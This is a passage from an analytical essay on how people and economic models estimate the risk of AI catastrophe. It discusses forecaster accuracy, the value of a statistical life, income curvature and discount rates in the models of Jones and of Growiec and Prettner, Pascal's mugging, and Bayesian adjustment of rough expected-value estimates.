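| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
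| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. General pessimism about technology does not explain this, because both groups were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Experts forecast $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters $4.50, but the actual cost in 2024 was $7.50.

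The experts' better record on these four questions is weak evidence for their higher estimates of the danger. In the same tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on the short-term questions and their view of any long-term risk, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Four results are also a small sample, and they were not independent, since the same general improvement in AI probably affected all of them.

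Predicting faster progress is also different from predicting disaster. Someone could have expected AI to win a gold medal in 2025 and still think people will keep control of it. The economist Ezra Karger, who worked on the tournament, agreed in an 80,000 Hours interview (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that the two kinds of question depend on different beliefs. Short-term questions concern things like computing costs, whereas long-term ones depend on how governments and economies respond over decades.

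Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, always predicting no change and always predicting that the current trend would continue. Those rules are of little help with an unprecedented event, because a forecaster who always predicts that humanity will survive another year will be right every year until the one in which it goes extinct.

*Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about two kinds of slower events, changes to national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Nobody could score some of these forecasts until 2022. Specialists did better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Expertise can therefore help over 25 years on some questions, though the nuclear specialists at least had earlier cases of countries acquiring weapons to learn from.

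Karger is more worried that researchers know very little about how well people forecast rare events. If 100 possible disasters each have a one-in-a-billion chance, almost certainly none will happen, and the results won't distinguish a forecaster who said one in a million from one who said one in a billion. He thinks the experts and the superforecasters could both be wrong in the same direction, so the truth need not lie between their estimates. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they considered the risks too low to be interesting, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster.

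Debate does not necessarily bring such people closer to agreement either. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find the questions whose answers would most change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

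### What better procedures can fix

Researchers have designed elicitation procedures, which are set ways of obtaining probability estimates from people, to reduce some of these errors. The cyberattack models used one called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate. The group then discusses its reasons, each expert privately revises their estimate, and the organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically. Keeping the estimates private makes it harder for a senior person to dominate, and the discussion lets experts discover that they have understood a question differently.

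The Delphi study illustrates the second benefit. Its list included possible harm to AI systems themselves, which experts rated low. Their written comments showed that they had struggled to apply a scale that covered only harm to people and institutions. The researchers left the ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat them as a judgement that the issue was unimportant. Without the comments, they would probably have missed the problem with the scale.

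There is also good evidence that combining answers improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the gap between an average student and one who beats 84% of the class. But a median keeps any bias that most of the group shares, and the low probabilities for AI progress were already group figures. If a percentage box or a five-level scale pushes everyone's answer up, the median will also be too high.

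Survey organisers have to vary the question to deal with those effects. Grace and colleagues gave different wordings to random groups, which revealed the gap between 5% and 10%. A survey could also collect percentages from some people and odds from others, offer lists of different lengths, and ask directly about the combined risk. These variations show how much of an estimate comes from the questionnaire, though they don't show which answer is right.

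Research on geopolitical forecasting suggests that experts would make matters worse by saying "unlikely" instead of giving a doubtful percentage, as critics might prefer. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which studies early warning of mass killings, that replacing numbers with phrases or a few broad categories makes forecasts less accurate. The most accurate forecasters lose the most information, and a colleague of Mellers noted that precise numbers helped especially with very rare events. "Unlikely" could describe both a 10% risk and a risk a thousand times smaller.

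Ranges express doubt better because they show the reader that the answer is uncertain. In the cyberattack models, experts gave a best guess and lower and upper limits for each input, and a computer drew many combinations from those ranges to produce a spread of possible results. The width of each range is still a judgement, though, and Murray and colleagues found that the nine experts differed greatly in how confident they were about their own uncertainty.

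Karger suggests a simpler use of the range: checking whether a decision would be the same at 0.3% and at 3%. If only American lives are counted, spending $310 billion a year on AI safety for ten years would have to reduce the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worth the cost. That is about 3% of the risk if the experts' estimate of 3% is right, and 30% of it if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.3% is. It might be reasonable to hope that such a large programme would cut the risk by 3%, but expecting a 30% cut would require strong evidence that the money would work. A government unsure which estimate is right should therefore also be unsure whether the programme is worth funding.

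Experts are scarce and expensive, so Murray and colleagues also asked AI language models to act as cybersecurity specialists. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones. Their quantity estimates were often much lower, and so was the resulting total risk. The ranges on these quantity estimates were also narrower, especially for the most capable AI. A human expert then checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

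Generating estimates with language models makes it easy to repeat a question with new wording or a different list of categories, which helps measure some of these biases. The models are much less useful for checking the experts, because they learn from what people have written, including experts' mistakes. Agreement between the two therefore does not show that either is accurate. Where they disagree, as they do about the number of attackers or the damage an attack would cause, only data from real attacks can show which is closer.

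## How bias enters through values and model structure

To decide how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, a government needs more than the exact probability of one. An analyst also has to value the lives at stake, decide how much the future counts and choose which consequences to include. Like the probability estimate, these inputs are human judgments, and no later event will show who was right about some of them.

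### Scope neglect inside the value of a life

Jones and many others start from a value of about $10 million for a statistical life. Economists estimate such values in two main ways, which Krupnick (2001), in *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity*, describes. One is to study wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more. Workers who take the riskier job are accepting

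$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

per expected death. The other way is to ask people in a survey what they would pay for a small cut in their own risk, then divide their answer by the size of the cut.

Dividing willingness to pay by the reduction in risk works only if people offer more for larger reductions. The EPA's workshop proceedings, *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), describe a survey about air bags in which James Hammitt and John Graham tested this. Doubling the reduction in risk raised willingness to pay by only 23%. When the risks were larger, a 50% larger reduction raised willingness to pay by 6%. Nearly a third of respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000.

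There are possible justifications for offering similar sums to save 2,000 birds or 200,000, but they are weaker when people pay to reduce their own risk of death. Someone who pays $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying is still almost as rich as before and has just as much reason to stay alive, so they should be willing to pay nearly $100 to remove another risk of the same size. For small risks, the payment should therefore be roughly proportional to the reduction in risk.

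In the EPA's example, people pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk, which implies that a life is worth $10 million. If they offered the same $100 to avoid a risk ten times as large, the implied value would fall to $1 million. Hammitt and Graham's respondents were a little more sensitive than that. They offered 23% more for each doubling of the risk, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3 in the power law used earlier for the water survey. The table applies that exponent to larger risks, starting from the same $100.

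| Risk avoided | Payment if proportional | Payment with an exponent of 0.3 | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $200 | $2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $400 | $400,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $790 | $79,000 |

The survey covered a much narrower range, so the lower rows are only an illustration. But they show how scope neglect can affect the value of a life, the number that is supposed to correct for it. An analyst who relies on surveys can raise or lower that value by choosing how large a risk to ask about.

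In some surveys, the amount people would pay to reduce a risk of death has not risen in proportion to the reduction. A British study in 1985 found no significant difference between what people would pay to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death on a bus trip and what they would pay to avoid a 7 in 100,000 risk. In a Canadian survey that Krupnick describes, the value of a life ranged from about C$1.2 million to C$3.8 million, depending on the size of the risk reduction. *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues, 2001) found that payments did rise with the reduction in both Canada and the United States, but the resulting values of a life still ranged from $930,000 to $4.8 million.

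### Wages and dots

Defenders of the $10 million figure can reply that it does not depend mainly on surveys. In 1999 the EPA used 26 studies, most of them about wages in dangerous jobs. Wage studies measure how much more riskier jobs pay, so they don't require anyone to answer a question about a tiny probability. If workers largely ignored the size of a risk, pay would hardly rise with danger, and the estimate would be too low. A survey about one very small risk is more likely to give an estimate that is too high, because the analyst divides the ordinary-sized sum people say they would pay by a tiny probability.

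Estimates of the value of a statistical life based on wages are reliable only if workers know how dangerous their jobs are and economists can separate pay for danger from pay for skill or unpleasant hours. The workers in these studies were mainly men of prime working age facing sudden accidents. The EPA's central estimate was $5.8 million in 1997 dollars, within a range from $700,000 to $16.3 million, so an analyst could find support for values more than 20 times apart.

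Better surveys can also reduce the insensitivity. Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham interviewed 1,104 Americans by telephone about a side-impact air bag. Some were told it would cut their yearly risk of dying in a crash from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, and others were told it would cut the risk by half as much, from 2.0 to 1.5 in 10,000. Most had been mailed a picture to help them understand the risk, either a sheet of 25,000 dots or a ladder of familiar risks on a linear or logarithmic scale. The preliminary results, from the 1999 workshop, compare what people would pay for the two reductions. A ratio of 2 would mean that willingness to pay was proportional to the reduction in risk.

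| Visual aid | Larger payment ÷ smaller payment | Fall in the implied value of a life when the reduction doubles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 45% |
| Linear ladder | 1.37 | 31% |
| Logarithmic ladder | 1.65 | 17% |
| 25,000 dots | 1.92 | 4% |

The published version of *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001) reports that among people who saw the dots or the logarithmic ladder, answers were consistent with being proportional to the size of the risk reduction. Among people who saw no picture, answers did not vary significantly with that size. This is the best evidence that scope neglect in these surveys comes partly from confusion about small numbers, which researchers can reduce. However, the study covers only a twofold difference between two very small risks, and applying its result to AI catastrophe means extrapolating much further.

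### From a small personal risk to a risk for everyone

Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person by applying a value derived from risks of around 1 in 10,000 to a risk a hundred times as large. At the same rate, avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million, which most people do not have. At some point, willingness to pay must therefore grow more slowly than the risk, even among people who understand the numbers.

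The risk also differs in kind, because a worker who dies in an accident leaves a family and a society behind. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) points out that the calculation treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that counting this feeling could lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that people may accept dangers to themselves more readily than humanity should accept a danger to everyone, since an individual's children can outlive them.

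Government spending suggests a much lower value per life. The economist Joshua Gans reports that at a conference where Jones presented the spending calculation, Judy Chevalier inferred a value of about $750,000 from what society spends on asteroid defence. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $7,500 per person. Spending $310 billion a year on AI safety would have to reduce the risk by about 1 in 800 a year, instead of 1 in 11,000, to break even on American lives.

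Posner assumed a value for each life and concluded that governments spent too little on asteroids, whereas Chevalier's method assumes that governments spend the right amount, which implies that they value lives less. The spending figures don't show which assumption is correct. If governments neglect asteroids because officials round small probabilities down to zero, the $750,000 reflects the same intuition that explicit arithmetic was meant to replace.

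### How fast extra income loses value

An extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists use a number, which Jones writes as γ, to describe how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises. If income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2 and an eighth when γ is 3. AI's main promised benefit is wealth, so the higher γ is, the less extinction risk that benefit can justify.

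Jones works this out in a deliberately simple model, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In it, running an advanced AI for a year raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life at $250,000, about six times annual consumption of $40,000. The 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. Society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, when the loss and the gain are equal.

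As people become richer, each year of life is worth more to them compared with extra consumption. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of a year of life is

6 + ln(c) when γ = 1, and 7c − 1 when γ = 2.

For the value to reach 10 when γ is 1, ln(c) has to be 4, so consumption must rise about 55-fold. When γ is 2, c needs to reach only 11 ÷ 7, or about 1.57.

| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of running the AI | Extinction risk accepted |
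|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

Changing γ from 1 to 2 lowers the existential risk that society should accept in Jones's model from one in three to one in 25. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% rather than 1%, the first year brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so society should stop at once whether γ is 1 or 2. Jones describes the 1% and 2% as "completely made up" and presents them as illustrations.

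Economists have some evidence about γ from how people save and respond to ordinary risks, and many estimates are above 1. Nobody has observed people trading wealth against extinction, so using those estimates here is a judgement. If γ is 1 or less and AI brings unlimited wealth, the calculation supports accepting any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that economists tend to use higher values. That's sensible, but it means that intuition about the result influences the choice of γ.

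### A hidden number in a second model

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about AI that takes over all human work and economic decisions. In their model, a benevolent planner chooses between 1.75% growth without such AI and much faster growth with it, but the AI brings a one-time risk that everyone dies immediately. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a risk of 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if γ is 1.5 and about 0.001%, or 1 in 87,000, if γ is 2. They conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe.

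Jones gets an acceptable risk of 4.9% from a model with a similar one-time risk, a γ of 2 and 10% growth. The two results differ by a factor of more than 4,000, and the different growth and discount rates can't explain a gap this large. Most of it comes from how much better each model assumes it is to be alive than dead. Jones sets this using the value of a statistical life. Growiec and Prettner instead assume that life has no value at the bare minimum of consumption, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would make the minimum a dollar a year if average consumption is $47,000.

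That assumption makes life very valuable when γ is high. The table shows the value of a year of life that it implies, and the results of the same calculation with Jones's figure of six and everything else unchanged.

| γ | Risk accepted, as published | Implied value of a year of life | Risk accepted if a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 years' consumption | 59% |
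| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 years' consumption | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 years' consumption | 8% |

For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the highest of these values comes to nearly $2 billion for each year of life. No wage study supports anything close to that. The choice of γ still matters after the correction, since the acceptable risk ranges from 8% to 59%. But Growiec and Prettner's finding that almost no risk is tolerable when γ is above 1 depends on a starting value that few readers would notice.

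### Discounting and people not yet born

A discount rate reduces the weight of future benefits. At 5% a year, $105 next year counts the same as $100 today. This makes sense for money, because a person can invest $100 now and have more later. It is much harder to defend for lives. The economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh gives an example in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Discounting lives at 5% implies that Christopher Columbus was worth more than all eight billion people alive today. Over 500 years, one life counts as much as

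1.05^500 ≈ 39 billion

later ones. At 3% the figure is 2.6 million, and at 1% it is 145.

In this example, intuition corrects the model. The intuition seems trustworthy despite the very large number involved, because people can think that a person's worth does not depend on their date of birth without picturing eight billion people. The calculation also helps, since a 5% discount rate looks like a harmless technical setting until someone works out its effect over five centuries.

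Removing the discount rate causes different problems. If humanity could survive forever and every year counted equally, the future would have infinite value, and no finite benefit could justify even a tiny risk of losing it. Analysts therefore tend to pick a small positive rate, and their choice can decide the answer. With a discount rate of 5%, γ at 1.5 and growth at 30%, Growiec and Prettner find that their planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 118 years after AI took over. With a discount rate of 1%, extinction would have to come at least 613 years after.

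Even the direction of the discount rate's effect is hard to guess. A lower rate makes a distant extinction look worse, but in the same model it can make an immediate risk more acceptable, because the survivors' future wealth counts for more. With γ at 1, cutting the rate from 5% to 1% raises the acceptable immediate risk from 34% to 69%.

An analyst must also decide whether people who may never be born count at all. Leigh says it is hard to believe that extra lives worth living have no moral value, but defenders of person-affecting views disagree. Surveys could show how many people hold each view, but the majority could be wrong.

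### What the models leave out

Leaving an outcome out of a model has the same effect as setting its value to zero, but is harder to notice. Jones shows how large the effect can be by adding one benefit to the model with a one-time risk. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, doubling the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable extinction risk rises from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2. Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra income does.

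Including longer lives in the model can reverse the effect of caring more about the future. Jones considers an AI that brings unlimited wealth at once, then lowers the discount rate so that later generations count for more. With γ at 2 and no effect on lifespans, this reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Someone could therefore use concern for future generations to argue for extreme caution or for accepting a very high risk, depending on whether the model includes lower death rates.

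Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which would make accepting a large risk now less attractive. Growiec and Prettner omit accidents and deliberate misuse, and they say this makes their estimate of the danger too low. But they assume that a world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction, which makes refusing AI look better than it is. If advanced AI could help prevent pandemics or nuclear war, their planner should accept somewhat more risk from it.

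Animals could change the calculation even more. Leigh notes that vertebrates capable of feeling may outnumber people by between 1,000 and 100,000 to one, and cites an argument that most wild animals suffer more than they flourish. On that view, much of the value of human survival might come from people's ability to reduce animal suffering one day. Few governments would base AI policy on this argument, but leaving animals out of the calculation is still a moral choice.

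### When analysts prefer an answer

An analyst with this much freedom could work backwards from a conclusion. In 2017 the economist Robert Pindyck, co-author of the paper about averting several catastrophes, argued that people who model the damage from climate change can do this. They have so much choice over equations and inputs, he wrote, that they can get almost any result they want and so give scientific authority to what is really an opinion. The two AI models fit this description, since values that a modeller could defend produce acceptable risks of both 0.001% and 59%. Pindyck's argument does not show that any particular modeller has worked backwards in this way.

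Construction provides better evidence of slanted estimates. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28%, or 45% for railways. If the errors were honest, forecasts should be too high about as often as too low, and planners should learn from their mistakes, but the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. The researchers concluded that the best explanation was deliberate misrepresentation by people who wanted their projects approved.

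Selection could explain part of the pattern without any lying. If ten honest planners make random errors in their cost estimates and a government builds the three projects with the lowest estimates, it will tend to choose projects whose costs were underestimated. Readers of AI forecasts face a similar selection when the most striking estimates get the most attention. A government can look up what earlier railways cost and add the usual overrun to its forecasts, whatever caused that overrun, but nobody can work out the usual error in estimates of AI catastrophe.

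Analysts may also mislead themselves. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans the results of an imaginary test of a skin cream. Among patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. So 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but many people see the 223 and decide that the cream works. People who scored well on a numeracy test were more likely to answer correctly.

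Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and this gap was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues called the effect "motivated numeracy" and suggested that numerate people check the arithmetic mainly when they dislike the obvious answer. Replications have had mixed results, and some did not find that numerate people were more biased. It is unclear whether numeracy makes this bias worse, but there is little reason to think that it removes the bias.

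### Jones's move to Anthropic

Jones went on leave to join the Anthropic Institute, the research arm of the AI company Anthropic, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, a page from SIEPR, Jones's research institute at Stanford. The two papers on AI risk first appeared in 2023 and 2025, before the move. Jones reported having nothing to disclose in the earlier one.

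It isn't obvious which result Anthropic would prefer. It might welcome a finding that wealth justifies a one-in-three risk of extinction, because it earns money from AI, or a case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on reducing that risk, because it presents itself as unusually concerned about safety. Jones published both results, along with the conditions under which each fails.

The broader concern is that jobs at AI companies could limit what researchers study and publish. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), the AI researcher Stephen Casper argues that even the prospect of such a job can narrow what academics choose to study. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, compares these jobs to working for Exxon on climate change, and says former academics have sent him papers their new employers would not let them publish. The head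 of the Anthropic Institute responds that the institute produces better data for the world, even when the findings reflect badly on AI.

The same scrutiny should apply to people with an interest in the opposite conclusion. Researchers who study AI catastrophe get more work and funding when others take the danger seriously, and campaigners for a pause have reputations to protect. An interest is a good reason to check someone's inputs, but it doesn't mean they are wrong. The implausible value of life in Growiec and Prettner's paper came from two university economists with a public research grant.

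### Whether anyone checks the assumptions

Defenders of explicit arithmetic reply to Pindyck that a written assumption can be found and disputed. A minister who says that the benefits of AI are worth the risk also relies on some view of how much extra wealth matters, but leaves γ unstated, so nobody can look it up or test what happens when it changes.

Readers have done this with Jones's work. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, suggested changes and posted code so others could repeat the calculations. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to consider how long to pause AI development. In August 2025 Houlden added a notice that the code had mistakenly found a local optimum instead of the best answer overall. The corrected code favoured a pause in some cases.

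The correction came 16 months after the post, and other mistakes have lasted in print. Growiec and Prettner's table gives an acceptable risk of 0.0028, or 0.28%, when γ is 1.5, but their text gives it as "about 0.0028%", which is a hundred times too small. The error appears in an April 2026 version that thanks two reviewers and two editors. Readers can find it by comparing the text with the table. The implied value of a year of life is harder to find, because the paper says only that it starts from today's consumption and readers have to work backwards from the results.

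People also repeat results without stating the assumptions behind them. In the 2026 lecture, Leigh told the audience that Jones's model supported spending more than 8% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI. Listeners had no way to discover that the equation behind this figure counts many years of safety benefits but only one year of costs. The calculation was therefore as hard for them to challenge as a gut feeling, though it probably sounded more authoritative.

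Correcting errors will not settle every disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether unborn generations count may understand each other's models perfectly and still reach opposite conclusions. A modeller can help them most by publishing results for both views, as Jones does for different values of γ, so that they can see whether their disagreement changes the decision. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% would go ahead with Jones's fast-growth AI if γ is 1 or 2 but refuse if γ is 3, so the value of γ is worth arguing about. Someone who thinks the risk is 40% would refuse in all three cases, provided AI does not also lengthen lives.

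## When huge stakes and tiny probabilities mislead

Scope neglect can protect people as well as mislead them, because someone who barely reacts to larger numbers is hard to swindle with inflated ones. An analyst who multiplies any probability by any number of lives lacks this protection. Some arguments about AI catastrophe use numbers large enough for this to matter.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if the victim refuses. The threat is almost certainly a lie. But if the number is large enough, even a tiny chance that the threat is real makes the expected loss from refusing far greater than five dollars.

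Assigning lower probabilities to larger threats may not protect the victim, because a huge number can have a very short description. In a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, 3↑↑3 means 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. Adding another arrow gives 3↑↑↑3, a tower of powers, 3^(3^(3^...)), containing about 7.6 trillion threes. One formal version of Occam's razor halves a claim's probability for each extra binary digit in its description. If an arrow takes ten digits, adding one makes the claim about a thousand times less likely but increases the number of lives at stake by more than anyone could write out. The mugger can therefore raise the stakes much faster than the victim's probability shrinks.

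Perhaps another stranger would kill just as many people if the victim did pay, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky answers that they would have to cancel exactly, because even a tiny difference in their probabilities, multiplied by so many deaths, would still determine whether the victim should pay.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the French philosopher who argued that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven was worth any finite sacrifice. The mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers to repay Pascal the next day. Pascal gives a tenfold repayment a 1 in 1,000 chance. He thinks a 2,000-fold repayment is much less likely, since he doubts that the mugger has that much money. Because his probability falls as the promise grows, the larger offer doesn't persuade him.

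The mugger then claims magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Only then does the mugger name the promise, 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for a wallet worth one happy day:

10^18 × 10^−16 − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal hands over the wallet. Before hearing the promise, he had fixed the probability that the mugger would keep it, so the mugger could choose a promise large enough for its expected value to exceed the wallet's.

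Someone with ordinary scope neglect would have kept the wallet. With the exponent of 0.22 from the water survey, 10^18 happy days seem only about 9,000 times as good as one, and a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of them is worth practically nothing. But the same exponent leads to terrible choices about more plausible dangers. Removing a 1% chance that all eight billion people die scores 1.5, while saving ten people for certain scores 1.7, even though removing the risk saves 80 million lives on average.

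*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a free pint, arguing from plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action affects it. If the future could contain 10^52 lives, as Bostrom calculated elsewhere, a 1 in 10^40 chance that the pint saves it would be worth a trillion lives.

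### Adjusting for rough estimates

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) responds to donors who reason in a similar way. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it and co-founded the charity evaluator, had met many people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, because the stakes were so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

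Karnofsky starts by observing that most people would trust a restaurant's average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than an average of 5 stars from three. A beer-rating website accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the average for all beers, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then gets a rating of 3.97, and a beer with 100 gets 4.88.

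The same idea works for estimates of how much good an action does. Before seeing an estimate, a person has some expectation based on experience, called a prior. Let m be the average of the prior and s its standard deviation, which measures how widely values usually spread around that average. Let x be the new estimate and e the standard deviation of its error. If both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, then

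adjusted value = (m ÷ s² + x ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²).

The less precise number gets less weight. Suppose experience suggests that actions like this one have a value of about 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates a value of 1,000, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of 1,000. The adjusted value is

(1 + 0.001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 1.001.

The estimate has almost no effect. The table shows what happens when the estimate stays at 1,000 but becomes more precise.

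| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.001 |
| 100 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 500.5 |

If the error grows along with the estimate, a mugger gains nothing by adding zeros. An estimate of a million with an error of a million gives an adjusted value of 1.000001, which is lower than before. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common precaution of assuming that an estimate has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, which would still leave the estimate of a million with an expected value of at least 100.

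### What the bell curve assumes

The adjustment is this severe because a normal distribution makes extreme values almost impossible. With an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the true value is 1,000 or more is below 1 in 10^216,000. This is far smaller than the 10^−66 that Alexander told people never to use. Yet some actions, such as eradicating smallpox, have done vastly more good than a typical donation. Someone who held this prior would think it more likely that the history of smallpox was a hoax than that eradicating it did so much good.

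A log-normal distribution, in which values vary by multiplication, discounts large estimates less. Suppose a typical action has a value of 1 and one standard deviation means ten times more or less. If the error in an estimate of 1,000 has the same standard deviation, the adjusted median is halfway between 1 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, at about 32. Raising the estimate to a million makes the adjusted median about 32 times larger, so the mugger can again gain by adding zeros, although the adjusted value grows more slowly than the claim.

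The philosopher Toby Ord commented under the post that he agreed people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but he thought neither distribution was right for Pascal's mugger. The choice of distribution is crucial, and it depends on how common extremely valuable actions are, which people have little evidence about.

Karnofsky trusted his intuitive objections more than the formula. He thinks people usually can't write down a reasonable prior, and that an openly stated intuition can be more accurate than a very rough formula. He admits that going with one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants, and that a formula is easier for outsiders to check than an intuition.

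### When later dangers remain

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value reasoning but doubts that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable. *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1 ÷ r centuries, counting this one. That is five centuries if the risk is 20% and 50 if it is 2%.

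Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. The value of doing so is

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

The size of the risk cancels out of the calculation, so halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. Removing one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. The more dangerous the future is, the less humanity gains by escaping any one danger, because another is likely to follow.

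If the risk is 20% in every century and each century has ten billion lives, surviving this century gives humanity an expected 50 billion future lives. Reducing this century's risk by Bostrom's 10^−20 would then save an expected half a billionth of a life, instead of the 10^30 lives in his result.

Reducing extinction risk could still have enormous value if the present is unusually dangerous and the risk later falls to almost nothing. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth.

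| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares the first column to a weekend with a 20% chance of death each day, followed by a long life. Spending a lot to survive the weekend makes sense. If the danger lasted a year, survival would be so unlikely that enjoying the time left might be wiser.

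Thorstad finds little reason to expect such a fall in risk. The technologies that made the present dangerous will probably become more powerful, and people who hope that humanity will grow wiser seldom explain how. But in a footnote he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage other risks. That possibility is central to many arguments about AI catastrophe. Anyone who thinks advanced AI will either destroy humanity or protect it from everything else expects a short period of danger followed by very low risk. Thorstad's model shows how much depends on that belief, but does not refute it.

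### How far today's safety reaches

The forum critic who found the error in Bostrom's multiplication also objects to his assumption that lowering the risk of extinction makes every possible future more likely in the same proportion, including the most valuable ones. The critic thinks that preventing a near-term extinction may mainly lead to slightly longer futures, such as one in which humanity dies out a little later.

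Suppose an action's effect on the probability of a future with value v is proportional to e^−v, where e is about 2.718. That future's contribution to the action's expected value is then proportional to v × e^−v, which is about 0.37 when v is 1, about 0.0005 when v is 10 and practically zero when v is 100. A less steep decline can also keep enormous values from dominating the total. If futures ten times as valuable are ten times harder to affect, they contribute no more than smaller ones.

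Other forum users replied that saving a baby from a dangerous illness usually adds decades to its life, not a few minutes. If humanity is in a similarly dangerous infancy, surviving it could lead to a very long future. The critic's exponential decline and Bostrom's equal proportions are both assumptions. Choosing between them requires a view about what happens after the danger has passed, which we can't get from multiplication.

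### A future with no expected value

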